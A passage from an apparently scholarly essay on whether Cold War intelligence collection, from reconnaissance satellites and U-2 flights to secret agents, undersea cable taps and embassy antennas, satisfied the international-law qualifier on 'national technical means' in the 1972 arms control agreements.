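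The Soviet position on observation was less consistent. During the failed summit of May 1960, de Gaulle teased Khrushchev about a Soviet spaceship that passed over Paris sixteen to eighteen times a day. According to the National Security Council minutes, Khrushchev replied that he did not care how many satellites flew over his territory. President Eisenhower recalled him adding that anyone could take all the pictures they wanted from the satellites. The Council decided that officials might quote the remark if anyone called reconnaissance satellites provocative, but Secretary of State Christian Herter warned that there were no official notes of the summit meeting.

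Khrushchev conceded little by saying this. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs only in August, and he was trying to distinguish the U-2 from everything else. That October, Zhukov argued the opposite, that spying from space was unlawful.

Soviet diplomats later supported Zhukov's position with two arguments. The first was that states might use space only for peaceful purposes and that military reconnaissance was not peaceful. The United States answered that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive". Soraghan thought both meanings tenable but found the American one stronger, since the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force but not ordinary defensive activity. In 1962 and 1963 the Soviet Union stopped pressing for a general ban on military activity in space separate from general disarmament, but it still objected to reconnaissance.

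The second argument was more radical. A Soviet representative at the United Nations described a state's military secrets as "something guarded by a sovereign state" and called any attempt to observe them an intrusion, whatever the means. In April 1963 another Soviet representative, Nikolai Fedorenko, said that the observer's altitude was immaterial. On this theory, a U-2, a satellite, and a ship with a listening antenna on the high seas all violate sovereignty in the same way.

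Soraghan objected that espionage traditionally involves secretly entering a state's territory, and that even the Soviet Union did not claim territory up to satellite altitudes. Soraghan also argued that almost every country punishes spying under its own law, but countries that had been spied on had not sought redress under international law, and that the theory would let a state extend its sovereignty to any fact it decided to keep secret.

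But he did not think the Soviet idea was entirely new. Courts have sometimes let a state apply its law to acts abroad that have effects at home, so international law does not always limit a state's jurisdiction to its own territory. The Soviet theory extended that idea much further than other states were likely to accept.

### The attempt to ban satellite reconnaissance

The Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration of principles for outer space to a UN legal subcommittee in June 1962. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) records that the Soviet Union submitted a draft to the full committee on 10 September. According to *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a newspaper report from April 1963, the clause on reconnaissance declared using satellites to collect intelligence "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in the conquest of outer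 space".

Czechoslovakia and Romania supported the ban, while Australia, Britain and the United States opposed it. Neutral countries mostly took no position. The committee had also agreed to work by consensus, so the United States could block a ban and the Soviet Union could block an endorsement.

In 1962 an interagency committee wrote in its secret *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* that the United States was unlikely to gain wide support for a UN statement that reconnaissance from space was lawful. The committee advised against forcing a decision unless the United States was sure of a majority. In the meantime, officials were to say "observation of the earth" instead of "reconnaissance" where they could, and to treat the Soviet cosmonaut Titov's observations from orbit as equally peaceful.

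The United States would state its legal position openly if the Soviet campaign left no alternative. The draft proposed saying that reconnaissance "from areas beyond the sovereignty of a state is not unlawful", which is the location rule in its plainest form, and that outer space was free in the same way as the high seas. Senator Albert Gore publicly compared outer space to the high seas at the United Nations on 3 December 1962.

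The American fear of losing a vote shows that the legality of satellite reconnaissance was not yet generally recognized in 1962. But the prohibition the Soviet Union sought wasn't generally recognized either. Had the qualifier applied then, it would have allowed satellite reconnaissance if states may observe another state from outside its territory unless a rule forbids it, and excluded it if they need permission.

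### How the dispute ended without an agreement

The Soviet campaign stopped in 1963. In July, two months after his government had called satellite observation illegal, Khrushchev suggested to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a nuclear test ban. A prominent Soviet lawyer, E. Korovin, repeated the claim of illegality in September. Soviet writers continued to call satellite observation espionage after that, but Soraghan found no later Soviet statement that it broke international law.

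In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. It proclaimed that all states were free to use space in accordance with international law, and it didn't mention reconnaissance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the main principles binding. Under Article I, all states may freely explore and use outer space. Article II forbids any state to appropriate it by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article III requires states to act there in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter.

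Article II is the legal basis for the location rule in space. No state can own the region a satellite passes through, so the satellite isn't in anyone's territory. Articles I and III are less decisive, because they refer back to general international law just as the 1972 qualifier does. Soraghan, and later Harris, concluded that this wording left the Soviet Union free to revive its objection to spying from orbit.

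The treaty did at least weaken the argument from peaceful purposes. Article IV limits the moon and other celestial bodies to peaceful use, but not orbits around the earth. Both the American and Soviet drafts had omitted this limit for orbits, even though other delegations asked for it.

Soraghan did not know why the Soviet Union had changed its position. Judging by his figures, a likely reason is that it had begun to depend on reconnaissance satellites itself. It reportedly launched three in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. By March 1966 it had flown at least 47 such missions. A doctrine that let each state act against threats from space would also have let others interfere with Soviet spacecraft.

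The detail of the photographs is also unlikely to have been the real legal problem, because Soviet legal objections faded while the pictures were improving. In May 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser expected satellites to have a resolution of about 20 feet, while the U-2's was probably between five and seven. Soraghan put American satellites at about eight feet or better by the mid-1960s. The Soviets could not have known the exact figures, but according to the 1962 draft report, they could make a reasonable estimate from the U-2 cameras they had captured.

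The National Reconnaissance Office's internal paper of June 1970 described the result as tacit mutual acceptance. Each side knew that the other was photographing it from space, and each had stopped objecting. The paper expressed doubt about whether this acceptance extended to new signals-intelligence satellites, which intercept radio and radar transmissions.

This was a practical worry. The United States had only a rudimentary ability to intercept from space the telemetry that Soviet missiles sent to the ground during tests. According to The Space Review, the CIA was overseeing work on RHYOLITE, a satellite that promised to do this much better. The Soviet Union could hardly have accepted in advance a system whose abilities it did not know.

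### Applying the location rule

If the test is location, collection from outside a state's territory satisfies the qualifier as far as sovereignty is concerned, and collection from inside it needs that state's permission. This rule gives a fairly clear answer in most cases, though some depend on facts or boundaries that the two governments might dispute.

An aircraft can fly along a border or coast and point its camera sideways into the country. The location rule allows this from over the high seas, or from another country's airspace with that country's permission. Under the Soviet theory of guarded secrets it would be unlawful, and a Soviet statement at the United Nations extended that theory to observation from the high seas. This went beyond the complaints that Lissitzyn had studied. But the Soviet Union contradicted the theory in practice by observing other countries' coasts in the same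 way.

The harder problem in 1972 was where the high seas began, because the Soviet Union claimed territorial waters twelve nautical miles wide and the United States recognized only three. An American plane eight miles from the Soviet coast would therefore have been outside Soviet territory under the American limit but inside it under the Soviet one. The qualifier could not resolve that dispute, because states did not yet generally recognize either width.

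The United States also listened to missile tests from ground stations in countries around the Soviet Union. These stations needed the consent of the host country, not of Moscow, because they were on the host's territory. In 1960 Khrushchev threatened to strike bases in countries that helped with overflights, calling those countries accomplices in aggression against Soviet territory. That description does not fit a station that receives signals after they have left Soviet territory. A sensor planted on Soviet soil would differ because it would be inside the state it observes.

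Such stations could still fail the qualifier if the United States refused to leave after the host withdrew its consent, because they would then violate the host's sovereignty. The 1962 draft report noted reluctance in Japan, Zanzibar and Nigeria about American satellite tracking facilities, which some people suspected of having a military use. The qualifier requires consistency with international law generally, not only with duties owed to the other party, so the Soviet Union could argue that a station kept without consent had lost its protection. Whether it could rely on a wrong done to another state is uncertain, but the wording does not rule it out.

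Balloons are legally aircraft, even though they can drift above ordinary air traffic and have no engine, because the atmosphere holds them up, whereas a satellite stays in orbit. In 2022 Australian and American military lawyers concluded in a joint memo that a high-altitude balloon collecting intelligence is a state aircraft and needs permission to enter foreign airspace. An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023 after it had crossed the United States. China denied that the balloon was spying, and the Pentagon later said that it had not collected intelligence during the crossing. A state balloon that enters foreign airspace without permission violates that airspace whether or not its sensors are working, although whether it was spying matters politically.

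No treaty sets an upper boundary for airspace, but this has mattered little so far, even for balloons. Galliford uses about 100 kilometres, and lawyers in the 1960s generally put the boundary no higher than the lowest altitude at which a satellite could stay in orbit. Aircraft and balloons fly far below either line. If a new kind of vehicle could loiter above aircraft and balloons but below satellites, states would have to choose a boundary.

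A state's consent can make an observation flight over its territory lawful. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, although the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. An Open Skies plane might carry a camera like the U-2's over the same kind of target, but its flight would be lawful because the treaty is a special agreement authorizing it under Article 3 of the Chicago Convention.

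Galliford groups the ABM Treaty with Open Skies as an agreement that allows intelligence collection in the parties' airspace, and quotes another scholar who found an "affirmative right to spy" in the ABM Treaty. If this were right, the qualifier would not have excluded the U-2. But the argument is circular, because Article XII authorizes NTM only if their use is consistent with general international law. That law requires permission for a flight through foreign airspace, so Article XII cannot itself be the permission. Open Skies, by contrast, expressly provides for such flights.

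### Was it location or acceptance?

On the rival reading, satellites became lawful mainly because states accepted them, rather than because of their location. Considerable evidence supports this reading. Nothing in the 1944 text puts an orbit outside national airspace, and states could have claimed sovereignty much higher than they did. They let satellites pass, and the rule followed. The Soviet Union then denied for about three years that satellite reconnaissance was lawful, and the issue faded only when it dropped that objection. The 1970 worry about signals-intelligence satellites also makes most sense if acceptance protected a satellite, since these would be in space just as the photographic ones were.

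This reading combines two kinds of acceptance. States first accepted that satellites could pass overhead, which helped determine where territory ends. The superpowers later accepted that they would photograph each other from orbit. The location rule depends on the first, because any rule about territory requires states to agree roughly where territory is. Under the *Lotus* approach, a state may act outside other states' territory unless a rule forbids it, so the location rule does not require acceptance of photography from orbit.

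The second kind of acceptance would also be a weak source of law. Two states did most of the observing, and Soraghan suspected that others said little because the subject hardly concerned them. Such silence is better evidence of tolerance than of a belief that the observation was legal, which custom requires. If the satellites' legality depended on Soviet acceptance, Moscow could have made them illegal by withdrawing it. That would be hard to reconcile with a qualifier that refers to generally recognized principles, and with a treaty that depended on satellites.

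The location rule therefore better describes the law that the qualifier brought in. Acceptance probably better explains why the Soviet Union left the satellites alone, and the National Reconnaissance Office had reason to care more about that. The two readings give different results when a state uses a new method from a place where it is entitled to be. Under the location rule, a telemetry satellite was as lawful on its first day in orbit as a camera satellite that had been flying for years. The acceptance rule would have left its status uncertain until the Soviet Union discovered it and decided how to respond.

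## Secret agents and the disputed legality of peacetime espionage

A secret agent usually works inside the state whose secrets he collects, so the rule that makes satellites lawful does not cover him. Article XII seems to exclude him anyway, because it refers only to "technical" means, so the two governments did not have to decide whether spying was lawful. Lawyers still disagree about whether it is.

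### Why an agent is not a technical means

Demarest's *Espionage in International Law* (1996) defines espionage as the deceitful collection of intelligence by people whom the target has not authorized, on the orders of a government or organization that is hostile to the target or suspicious of it. It treats intercepted signals and photographs as separate kinds of intelligence. Popular writers use the word "spy" more broadly, for almost anything that gathers intelligence, including satellites and aircraft.

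Baker (2003) adopts this definition in *Tolerance of International Espionage* and points out that it puts NTM outside espionage. He adds that several arms control treaties authorize technical monitoring but none specifically legitimizes espionage. Steven Ratner, a law professor, seems to disagree. According to Michigan Law, he thinks international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that states obey treaties. The two may only be using different definitions, since Ratner's "spying" can include the use of satellites, which Baker's definition of espionage excludes.

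A person's involvement can't be the test, because people also operate technical systems. Powers was flying the U-2 when the Soviets shot it down. The use of equipment can't be the test either, since many agents carry cameras. The difference is probably whether the person or the equipment gets access to the information. The U-2 could take its pictures because of its altitude and lenses, and the pilot was there to fly the plane. An agent gets to a document through disguise, trust or a job in the right office, and his camera only saves him from copying it by hand. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent whose whole task is to leave a device behind.

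Chesterman calls "national technical means of verification" a euphemism for the two parties' intelligence activities. If the phrase covered all such activities, agents would count as NTM and only the qualifier could exclude them. That reading makes the word "technical" pointless, and it conflicts with the American paper of 1970 that distinguished "classical" collection from national means. How the qualifier would apply to agents still matters, though, because the same law governs any technical method that operates inside another state.

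Forcese (2016), in *Pragmatism and Principle*, reports that scholars are commonly divided into those who think peacetime espionage is illegal, those who think it is not illegal, and those who think it is neither legal nor illegal.

### The argument from sovereignty

Quincy Wright, an American international lawyer, argued in 1962 that states have a duty to respect one another's territorial integrity and political independence, and that a government breaches this duty when it sends an agent into another country in violation of local law, whatever the agent is looking for. Ingrid Delupis went further in 1984, arguing in a passage that Chesterman quotes that peacetime espionage by agents in another country is unlawful "even if it does not involve any 'trespass'". Her argument would cover an agent who arrives openly on a valid visa.

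A few courts have agreed with them. Navarrete and Buchan's *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (2019) cites *In re Flesche*, a 1949 Dutch case in which the court described peacetime espionage on a state's orders as an international wrong for which that state is responsible. Chesterman cites the same case for the rule that wartime espionage is not such a wrong. In 2008 the Federal Court of Canada refused to let the country's intelligence service carry out intrusive investigations abroad because they would infringe other states' sovereignty. The Dutch ruling is better evidence for the 1972 clause because it predates the clause, but one national court's opinion falls far short of general recognition that peacetime espionage is unlawful.

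Roger Scott, a US Navy lawyer, objected that spying may break another country's law without breaking international law. He is right to distinguish the two, since otherwise every foreign official who broke a parking rule would put his government in breach of international law. But Wright's argument can survive this objection because it relies on local law mainly as evidence of what the host state has consented to, and a state that makes spying a crime has plainly not consented to the entry of spies.

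Agents who never cross a border are harder for Wright to explain. In 1962 a CIA informant in the Soviet military supplied drawings of missile sites inside Russia. If he was a Soviet citizen in his own country, he intruded on nobody's territory, and the CIA may only have had to accept what he offered. F. A. Mann, another international lawyer, wrote in 1964 that a state may not allow "spies or informers" to operate abroad. That rule would cover the informant, but it would have to rest on something other than intrusion.

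The rule against intervening in another state's affairs does not seem to cover buying a secret, because the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment treated coercion as the essence of forbidden intervention, and a government that buys a secret does not coerce anyone. Espionage might instead breach the part of sovereignty that reserves governmental functions to the territorial state. Navarrete and Buchan doubt that the loss of a secret is enough to breach it, because satellites and foreign listening posts also obtain states' secrets and are lawful.

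The argument that espionage violates sovereignty is strongest against an intelligence officer who secretly crosses the border. It is weaker against one who enters on a visa, even though he obtained the host state's consent by deception, and weakest against a local official who sells documents.

### The argument from practice

Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Michael Reisman wrote in 1973 of a "deep but reluctant admission" that intelligence gathering is lawful if it stays within customary limits. Scott later argued that states had collected intelligence inside one another's territory by land, sea and air since time immemorial. On this view, almost all states spy and have come to tolerate being spied on.

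These writers do not defend everything a secret service might do, and Chesterman describes some habits that might mark the limits. For example, rival services exchanged captured agents during the Cold War, and governments often expel foreign agents instead of prosecuting them so that their own will get the same treatment. These habits could be the beginnings of legal rules, but they could equally be prudence between opponents who expect to deal with each other again.

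Scott's argument from long practice is least convincing for aircraft. The United States did not claim that years of U-2 flights had made them legal. Defenders of the argument need to explain why long practice would excuse spying on the ground but not from a plane.

Baker argues that international law preserves espionage as a tool for cooperation because spying can reveal treaty violations that other sources miss. Inspections usually follow a schedule, so a cheating state can prepare for them. Satellites cannot see inside closed buildings or reveal a government's intentions, and India hid its preparations for a nuclear test by working out when satellites would pass overhead. A state's own declarations may be false. A government with only these sources might refuse to sign a treaty, but one that can also spy can accept weaker inspections than it would otherwise need. This helps when its own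 legislature would reject stronger ones.

This fits SALT fairly well, since Helms thought Soviet uncertainty about American agents would help discourage cheating. But it explains only why governments might tolerate spies, not why they would be legally obliged to. Governments can benefit from a practice and still want to be free to condemn and punish it. Baker himself writes that international law "neither endorses nor prohibits espionage", so he has not shown that espionage is lawful in the sense McDougal and his colleagues meant.

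He also considers an argument from self-defence, that the right to resist an armed attack would be worth little to a state that could not see one coming. But this argument would justify U-2 flights as easily as secret agents.

### The view that no rule addresses espionage as such

In *Espionage in Transnational Law*, published in the spring that the SALT agreements were signed, Edmondson (1972) wrote that peacetime espionage was "best described as unrecognized". The law of war allowed a belligerent to employ spies and the enemy to execute them after a trial. Peacetime espionage had no such settlement, although Edmondson thought governments were beginning to create one by the way they handled particular cases.

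Some governments had said much the same at the Security Council in May 1960. Navarrete and Buchan quote the French delegate as saying that there were no rules of international law on gathering intelligence in peacetime, and the Polish delegate as saying that international law had never concerned itself with the subject. The Polish remark is more telling because Poland was an ally of the Soviet Union, which had just caught an American spy plane, and could conveniently have called spying illegal. Poland may have wanted to keep the debate on the violation of the Soviet border, where the Soviet case was strong and did not raise questions about Soviet agents.

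If no rule covers espionage as such, each operation has to be judged by the rules on what the spy did. Chesterman takes roughly this approach, as do Navarrete and Buchan. It is less permissive than it sounds, because international law has a rule about entering other countries, even if it may have none about secrets. *The Riddle of the Sands* (Terry 2020) also rejects the question of whether espionage is lawful in general, and concludes that individual operations are usually clearly unlawful.

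Many of the writers who decline to label espionage lawful or unlawful are therefore close to Wright's position. They disagree mainly with those who accept that an agent's entry would normally breach sovereignty but think customary law has made an exception for spies.

### Can practice that states deny and punish become law?

Navarrete and Buchan accept that spying is widespread but argue that most of it cannot count towards customary law because it is secret. In their account, custom develops when a state openly acts on a claim and others accept it or protest. A state that objects persistently while a new rule is forming can stay outside it. None of this can happen if other states don't know what has been done. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* likewise argues that secrecy gives other states no opportunity to react, so their silence is not acceptance. The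 International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, was slightly more cautious, saying in its report on custom that a secret physical act, such as bugging an embassy, "probably" does not count.

But spying often comes to light when agents defect or stand trial, and by 1972 every government must have known that others used them. Navarrete and Buchan allow that practice can count once it becomes public, so a lot depends on what governments say when they are caught spying.

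They apply a test from the 1986 Nicaragua judgment. If a state breaks a recognized rule and then defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, it confirms the rule. To create a new exception, it must claim a new right, and other states must share the claim in principle. Governments caught spying hardly ever claim such a right. They deny the operation, refuse to comment, call it a mistake or offer a political excuse. In 2013, after reports that Australian embassies were spying on their hosts, Prime Minister Tony Abbott said that every government gathers information and knows that the others do too, but he did not claim a legal right to do so.

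National legislation is public, so it avoids the problem of secrecy. After the 2008 ruling, Canada changed its law in 2015 to let judges authorize investigations abroad "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state". Navarrete and Buchan find too few such laws to establish a general practice. The Canadian wording is also weak evidence for an exception, because telling judges to disregard other law does not imply that the other law permits the spying.

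Chesterman warns against reading a state's prosecution of a spy as a claim that the other government has broken international law, because the prosecuting state may only want to protect its secrets or discourage spying. In a parallel from the law of war, an American army manual of 1956 explains that an army punishes enemy spies to make their work dangerous and ineffective, even though employing them "involves no offense against international law". The parallel is imperfect because peacetime law, unlike the law of war, does not expressly deal with spies. But it does show that a state can punish an agent without accusing his government of a legal wrong.

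Denial is similarly ambiguous. Wright thought that frequent conduct does not become law if the states engaging in it sense that it is wrong. A government may deny an operation because it feels guilty, or to protect a source or avoid a quarrel. Its denial shows that it is not claiming a legal right, which is enough to stop a new custom from forming, but not that it believes it has broken the law.

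The fact that states spy does little to settle whether spying is legal, so the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Territorial sovereignty is an established rule, and whoever claims an exception must prove it. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues that because spying is so old and common, states probably never meant the rules on sovereignty and intervention to forbid it. If she is right, those who defend spying as legal have no exception to prove.

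This is probably the best version of the argument from practice, but it needs evidence that states understood sovereignty that way. Secret operations are poor evidence of a shared understanding. The U-2 affair shows that sovereignty covers at least one kind of spying. Deeks's argument could still hold for agents on the ground, about whom governments have made fewer legal arguments. But if Navarrete and Buchan could not establish an exception in 2019, it is hard to see how one could have been generally recognized when the clause was agreed in 1972.

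### What "consistent with" requires

The qualifier requires each party to use its NTM in a manner "consistent with" certain principles. This could mean either that the use must not break any of the principles or that the principles must affirmatively permit it. If the law does not address a method, the method satisfies the qualifier only on the first reading.

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 supports the first reading. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the steamer reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers have taken this to mean that states may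 do whatever international law does not forbid. Liu (2023), in *A Meta-Critique of Frontier Scholarships on the Laws of Peacetime Espionage*, lists this principle among the grounds for treating espionage as permissible even though no rule makes it legal.

The *Lotus* principle is open to dispute, since the judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case. But the qualifier's wording and the treaty's purpose support the same reading. Conduct is ordinarily consistent with a principle if it does not conflict with it, and "generally recognized" describes the principles, not the methods of monitoring. In 1972 states had not clearly recognized a right to photograph one another from orbit, so a strict requirement of positive recognition would have put the satellites in doubt. A looser requirement, which the general freedom to use outer space could satisfy, would allow the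 satellites but hardly differ from asking whether any rule forbids them.

For agents, the choice between the two readings matters much less, because under *Lotus* a state may not exercise its power inside another's territory unless a rule permits it. Someone who defends secretly sending an officer into the Soviet Union therefore can't rely on the absence of a prohibition. The only plausible permissive rule is the customary exception that Navarrete and Buchan reject.

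He might reply that an agent posing as a tourist exercises no power, since he arrests nobody and gives no orders. This reply has some force because the *Lotus* case was about criminal jurisdiction. Chesterman's broader reading, which covers any unauthorized entry, seems to fit an officer who enters secretly better, because control over who enters is a large part of what territorial sovereignty protects. It is less convincing for a Soviet official who hands over papers in Moscow. If no foreign state is exercising power there, the ordinary presumption applies again, and the absence of a prohibition favors the spy.

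The qualifier covers only generally recognized principles. States in 1972 generally recognized territorial sovereignty, but they did not generally agree on how it applied to spies. If the qualifier also requires agreement on how a principle applies, it would not exclude agents. That reading seems too demanding, because a party could then escape almost any principle by disputing how it applied. If agents counted as NTM, the qualifier would probably exclude officers sent secretly across a border, but it might not exclude officials recruited in their own country.

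### What the clause takes away from counter-intelligence

States are normally free to frustrate foreign intelligence services. Chesterman's discussion of arms control is mainly about how the 1972 clause limits that freedom. He uses the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a liberty and a claim-right. If a state has a liberty to do something, others cannot demand that it stop but may get in its way, whereas a claim-right gives others a duty not to interfere.

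A state at war has a liberty to use spies, but its enemy is free to catch them. Chesterman argues that Article XII gives each party a stronger right, a claim-right to collect intelligence on the other's compliance. Each gave up part of its freedom to guard its secrets in return for the same concession from the other.

His description is a little too broad, because the claim-right covers only collection by NTM that satisfy the qualifier. An agent counting missile launchers for the United States might have been checking the same limits as a satellite, but the Soviet Union could arrest him without breaching Article XII, while blinding the satellite would have been a breach. The agent had at most a liberty to spy, and only if peacetime espionage is lawful.

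Taken literally, Chesterman's word "euphemism" implies terms that neither government is likely to have accepted. If agents counted as NTM and their work satisfied the qualifier, the Soviet security police would have had to leave an American spy alone as long as he was collecting information about treaty compliance.

### Using what agents report

Article XII does not stop a government from acting on an agent's report, and an agent may learn what a satellite cannot detect. However, Baker's main example from a treaty dispute is hypothetical. North Korea revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2002, eight years after agreeing to freeze its work on such weapons. Baker suggests that effective espionage might have exposed the programme much earlier, while diplomacy could still have resolved the dispute.

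His account of Cuba in 1962 describes a real case, although no arms control treaty was at issue. Eight CIA reports indicated that Soviet ships were unloading missile parts in Cuban ports, and the United States sent U-2s to look. The drawings from the informant in the Soviet military then helped the United States confirm from the photographs that the Soviets were building missile sites. It made its case at the United Nations with the photographs, which it could show without exposing an agent.

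## Taps, planted sensors and embassy antennas

Planting a listening device in another country is an agent's work, because someone needs a disguise or a false story to reach the spot. The officer who plants it may be gone within hours, while the device goes on collecting for years. The word "technical" in the 1972 clause excludes the officer fairly easily, but not the device, which is a machine.

In *Breakout Warning*, Perry took NTM to mean the two countries' intelligence-gathering satellites and a few large ground radars, which would exclude taps and planted sensors. But the treaty contains no such list, and Perry also counted the interception of Soviet communications among American NTM, without specifying where the receiver had to be. A tap or a planted sensor is national and technical on any ordinary reading. Whether it is a means "of verification" depends on what it collects, and whether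 its use is lawful depends on the international-law qualifier.

### Equipment planted on Soviet soil

In the mid-1970s the CIA's Moscow station picked up stray signals from a microwave link between the Soviet Ministry of Defence and a nuclear weapons research centre at Troitsk, outside the city. James Olson, a former CIA officer, tells the story in Spyscape's podcast *The Nuclear Superhighway*. The CIA heard the speakers mention a safer system before the signals stopped. American satellite photographs soon showed a trench along the highway to Troitsk, with cable going into it.

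By 1978 Olson was working in Moscow under diplomatic cover. He disguised himself as a Russian worker, slipped away from his KGB watchers, climbed down a manhole beside the highway and spent about an hour and a half recording samples from the cables. His sensors picked up the signals through the metal sheathing without piercing it. By 1981 the CIA was ready to install a permanent tap. It worked until 1985, when Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, told the KGB where it was.

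It is less clear whose conversations the tap carried. In *Confessions of a Spy*, Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the journalist Pete Earley that the same operation was a wiretap on the KGB. The trench held many cables, so both descriptions could be right.

The tap does not look much like verification in either version. Olson describes a search for weapons secrets in general. The 1972 agreements did not limit warhead research, and the Interim Agreement had expired in 1977, although both governments said they would keep observing its limits. The ABM Treaty was still in force and banned developing some kinds of missile defence, so a weapons institute's telephone line might have carried evidence of a violation.

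A closer connection to the treaty would not have made the tap lawful, because it was on Soviet territory without Soviet permission. The location rule permits the satellites that photographed the trench but not the device inside it. The tap did no damage, but that would not make it lawful either, since the U-2 flights also did no damage and were still unlawful.

As Chesterman reads it, the *Lotus* rule covers using another state's territory as well as entering it. On that reading, the United States went on breaking the rule for as long as it kept the tap running. It would therefore not have helped an American lawyer to argue that the officer's visit, which was over in an afternoon, was espionage but the years of listening were the use of a technical means.

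Ames also told Earley about a plan that needed no secret entry. The CIA spent $60 million fitting a freight container with sensors. The container would travel west across the Soviet Union on the Trans-Siberian railway and take readings of nuclear warheads moving east on the same line. Ames warned the Soviets before the CIA had fully developed the system, and it never produced useful information. Ames, a convicted spy, is the only source for this story, so it is better evidence of the CIA's plans than of what happened on the railway.

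The 1972 agreements limited launchers and interceptors rather than warheads, so even a perfect reading of a passing warhead would have verified very little.

The container raises a different problem of consent because the Soviet railway would have accepted it as ordinary cargo, much as a border guard admits an intelligence officer who has a valid visa. But the CIA would have obtained that consent by hiding the sensors, so the consent probably would not have covered them. The sovereignty argument is still a little weaker here than for the manhole, because Soviet workers would have moved the equipment themselves. Spyware hidden in a product that the victim buys and installs would reach its target in much the same way.

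### The cable under the Sea of Okhotsk

The best-known tap of the period may have been outside the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, divers from the submarine USS *Halibut* attached a recording device to a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, between the Kamchatka peninsula and the Russian mainland. The operation, later known as Ivy Bells, continued for about a decade.

The tap's legality depends on its distance from the coast, which the published accounts give only loosely. Blitz, in *How Secret Underwater Wiretapping Helped End the Cold War*, puts the submarine "mere miles" from the coast. Malicious Life, a computer security podcast, describes the sea as formally international waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own and patrolled with warships. That claim went far beyond a twelve-mile limit, and it is hard to see how it could have counted as a generally recognized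 principle of international law.

A tap within three miles of the Soviet shore would have violated Soviet territory under either government's definition of territorial waters. Between three and twelve miles, whether it did would have depended on the same unresolved dispute that applied to aircraft flying along the coast. Beyond twelve miles, a tap would not have violated Soviet sovereignty.

The law of the sea protected undersea cables from damage, but not from taps that left them working normally. Both countries had joined the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, which required states to punish anyone who broke or injured a cable in a way that could interrupt communications.

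A Soviet lawyer could fairly have objected that the cable was state property, and that attaching a device to it, as the *Halibut*'s divers did, differs from receiving signals that have already escaped, as a satellite does. But the qualifier excludes only methods that violate a generally recognized principle of international law, and it is hard to name a principle from 1972 that forbade harmless contact with a cable on the high seas. The Okhotsk tap probably satisfied the qualifier if it lay far enough offshore.

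American officials also seem to have regarded location as the important point. According to The Washington Times' *Experts say Soviets learned 'nothing new' from NBC show* (1986), a 1975 newspaper article had revealed that American submarines tapped cables along the Soviet coast, which carried military messages too sensitive to send by radio. Pentagon officials then admitted to reporters that submarines gathered intelligence off Soviet shores, but denied that any had entered the three-mile limit. They were not making a legal claim to Moscow. The denial is also hard to reconcile with the 1975 article's report that an American submarine had photographed the underside of a Soviet one, apparently in Vladivostok harbour.

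The same article reported that the submarines watched Soviet submarines test their missiles. These observations are more directly relevant to arms control than most of the intelligence collected from inside Soviet territory, because the Interim Agreement limited missile launchers on submarines.

If the Okhotsk tap was both lawful and a means of verification, the Soviet Union had promised not to interfere with it and would have had to leave an American recorder on its own military cable. Neither government can have expected that in 1972. Harris's reading could avoid this result, because he thought there was "virtually no legal duty" to spare an NTM while it was collecting intelligence unrelated to the agreements. His reading is hard to apply to a satellite used for both verification and other intelligence, but it suits a tap that recorded all of a cable's traffic on the chance that some of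 it mattered.

### Listening from an embassy

From about 1960 the United States listened to Soviet leaders talking on their car telephones in Moscow. Burnham (1985) wrote in the *New York Times* that the equipment was probably only an antenna on the roof of the American embassy. The project was code-named Gamma Gupy. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA and Signals Intelligence* (2015), its listeners were in the embassy building in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the arms talks were under way.

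The Americans reportedly learned mostly personal information, including that some leaders were seriously ill and others had drinking problems. Burnham doesn't mention anything about missiles. An intelligence official told him that the telephones went dead in the early 1970s, after the columnist Jack Anderson wrote about the project, and that the voices were scrambled when they came back. Because that date is imprecise, it is uncertain whether anyone in the embassy could still follow the conversations when Nixon came to Moscow in May 1972.

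An embassy stands on the host country's territory, even though the host may not enter without permission. The antenna was therefore inside the Soviet Union, but it stood on a building that was there with Soviet consent. The location rule alone does not settle such a case, because the answer also depends on what the Soviet Union had consented to.

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations supplies most of that answer. The United States did not ratify it until November 1972, but its main rules were already widely accepted. Article 3 gives an embassy the task of finding out about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means". Article 27 requires the host's consent for a radio transmitter but does not mention receivers, which modestly supports treating an embassy's receiving antenna as lawful.

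Article 41 is the main difficulty. Its first paragraph requires diplomats to respect the host's laws, and its third forbids using the embassy in ways incompatible with its functions. Delupis argued from the first paragraph that diplomats who collect secret intelligence violate international law. Chesterman calls this reasoning "untenable", because it would turn almost any breach of local law into a breach of international law.

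His objection is weaker than his language suggests. A treaty that obliges diplomats to respect local law makes their breaches an international matter, even when they are trivial, and this is sensible because the host's courts cannot try them. Delupis's argument also has the advantage of not needing a general rule against spying. It applies to Olson in his manhole too, because he was accredited as a diplomat.

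The effect of the third paragraph depends on the words "lawful means". If they refer to the host's law as well as international law, secretly listening to the host's leaders is almost certainly not among an embassy's functions. If they refer only to international law, the antenna can reasonably be defended, because no treaty plainly forbade receiving a radio signal that reached the roof by itself. Chesterman cites the International Telecommunication Convention of 1973, which required its members to protect the secrecy of international correspondence, but that requirement did not cover a domestic call between two cars in Moscow.

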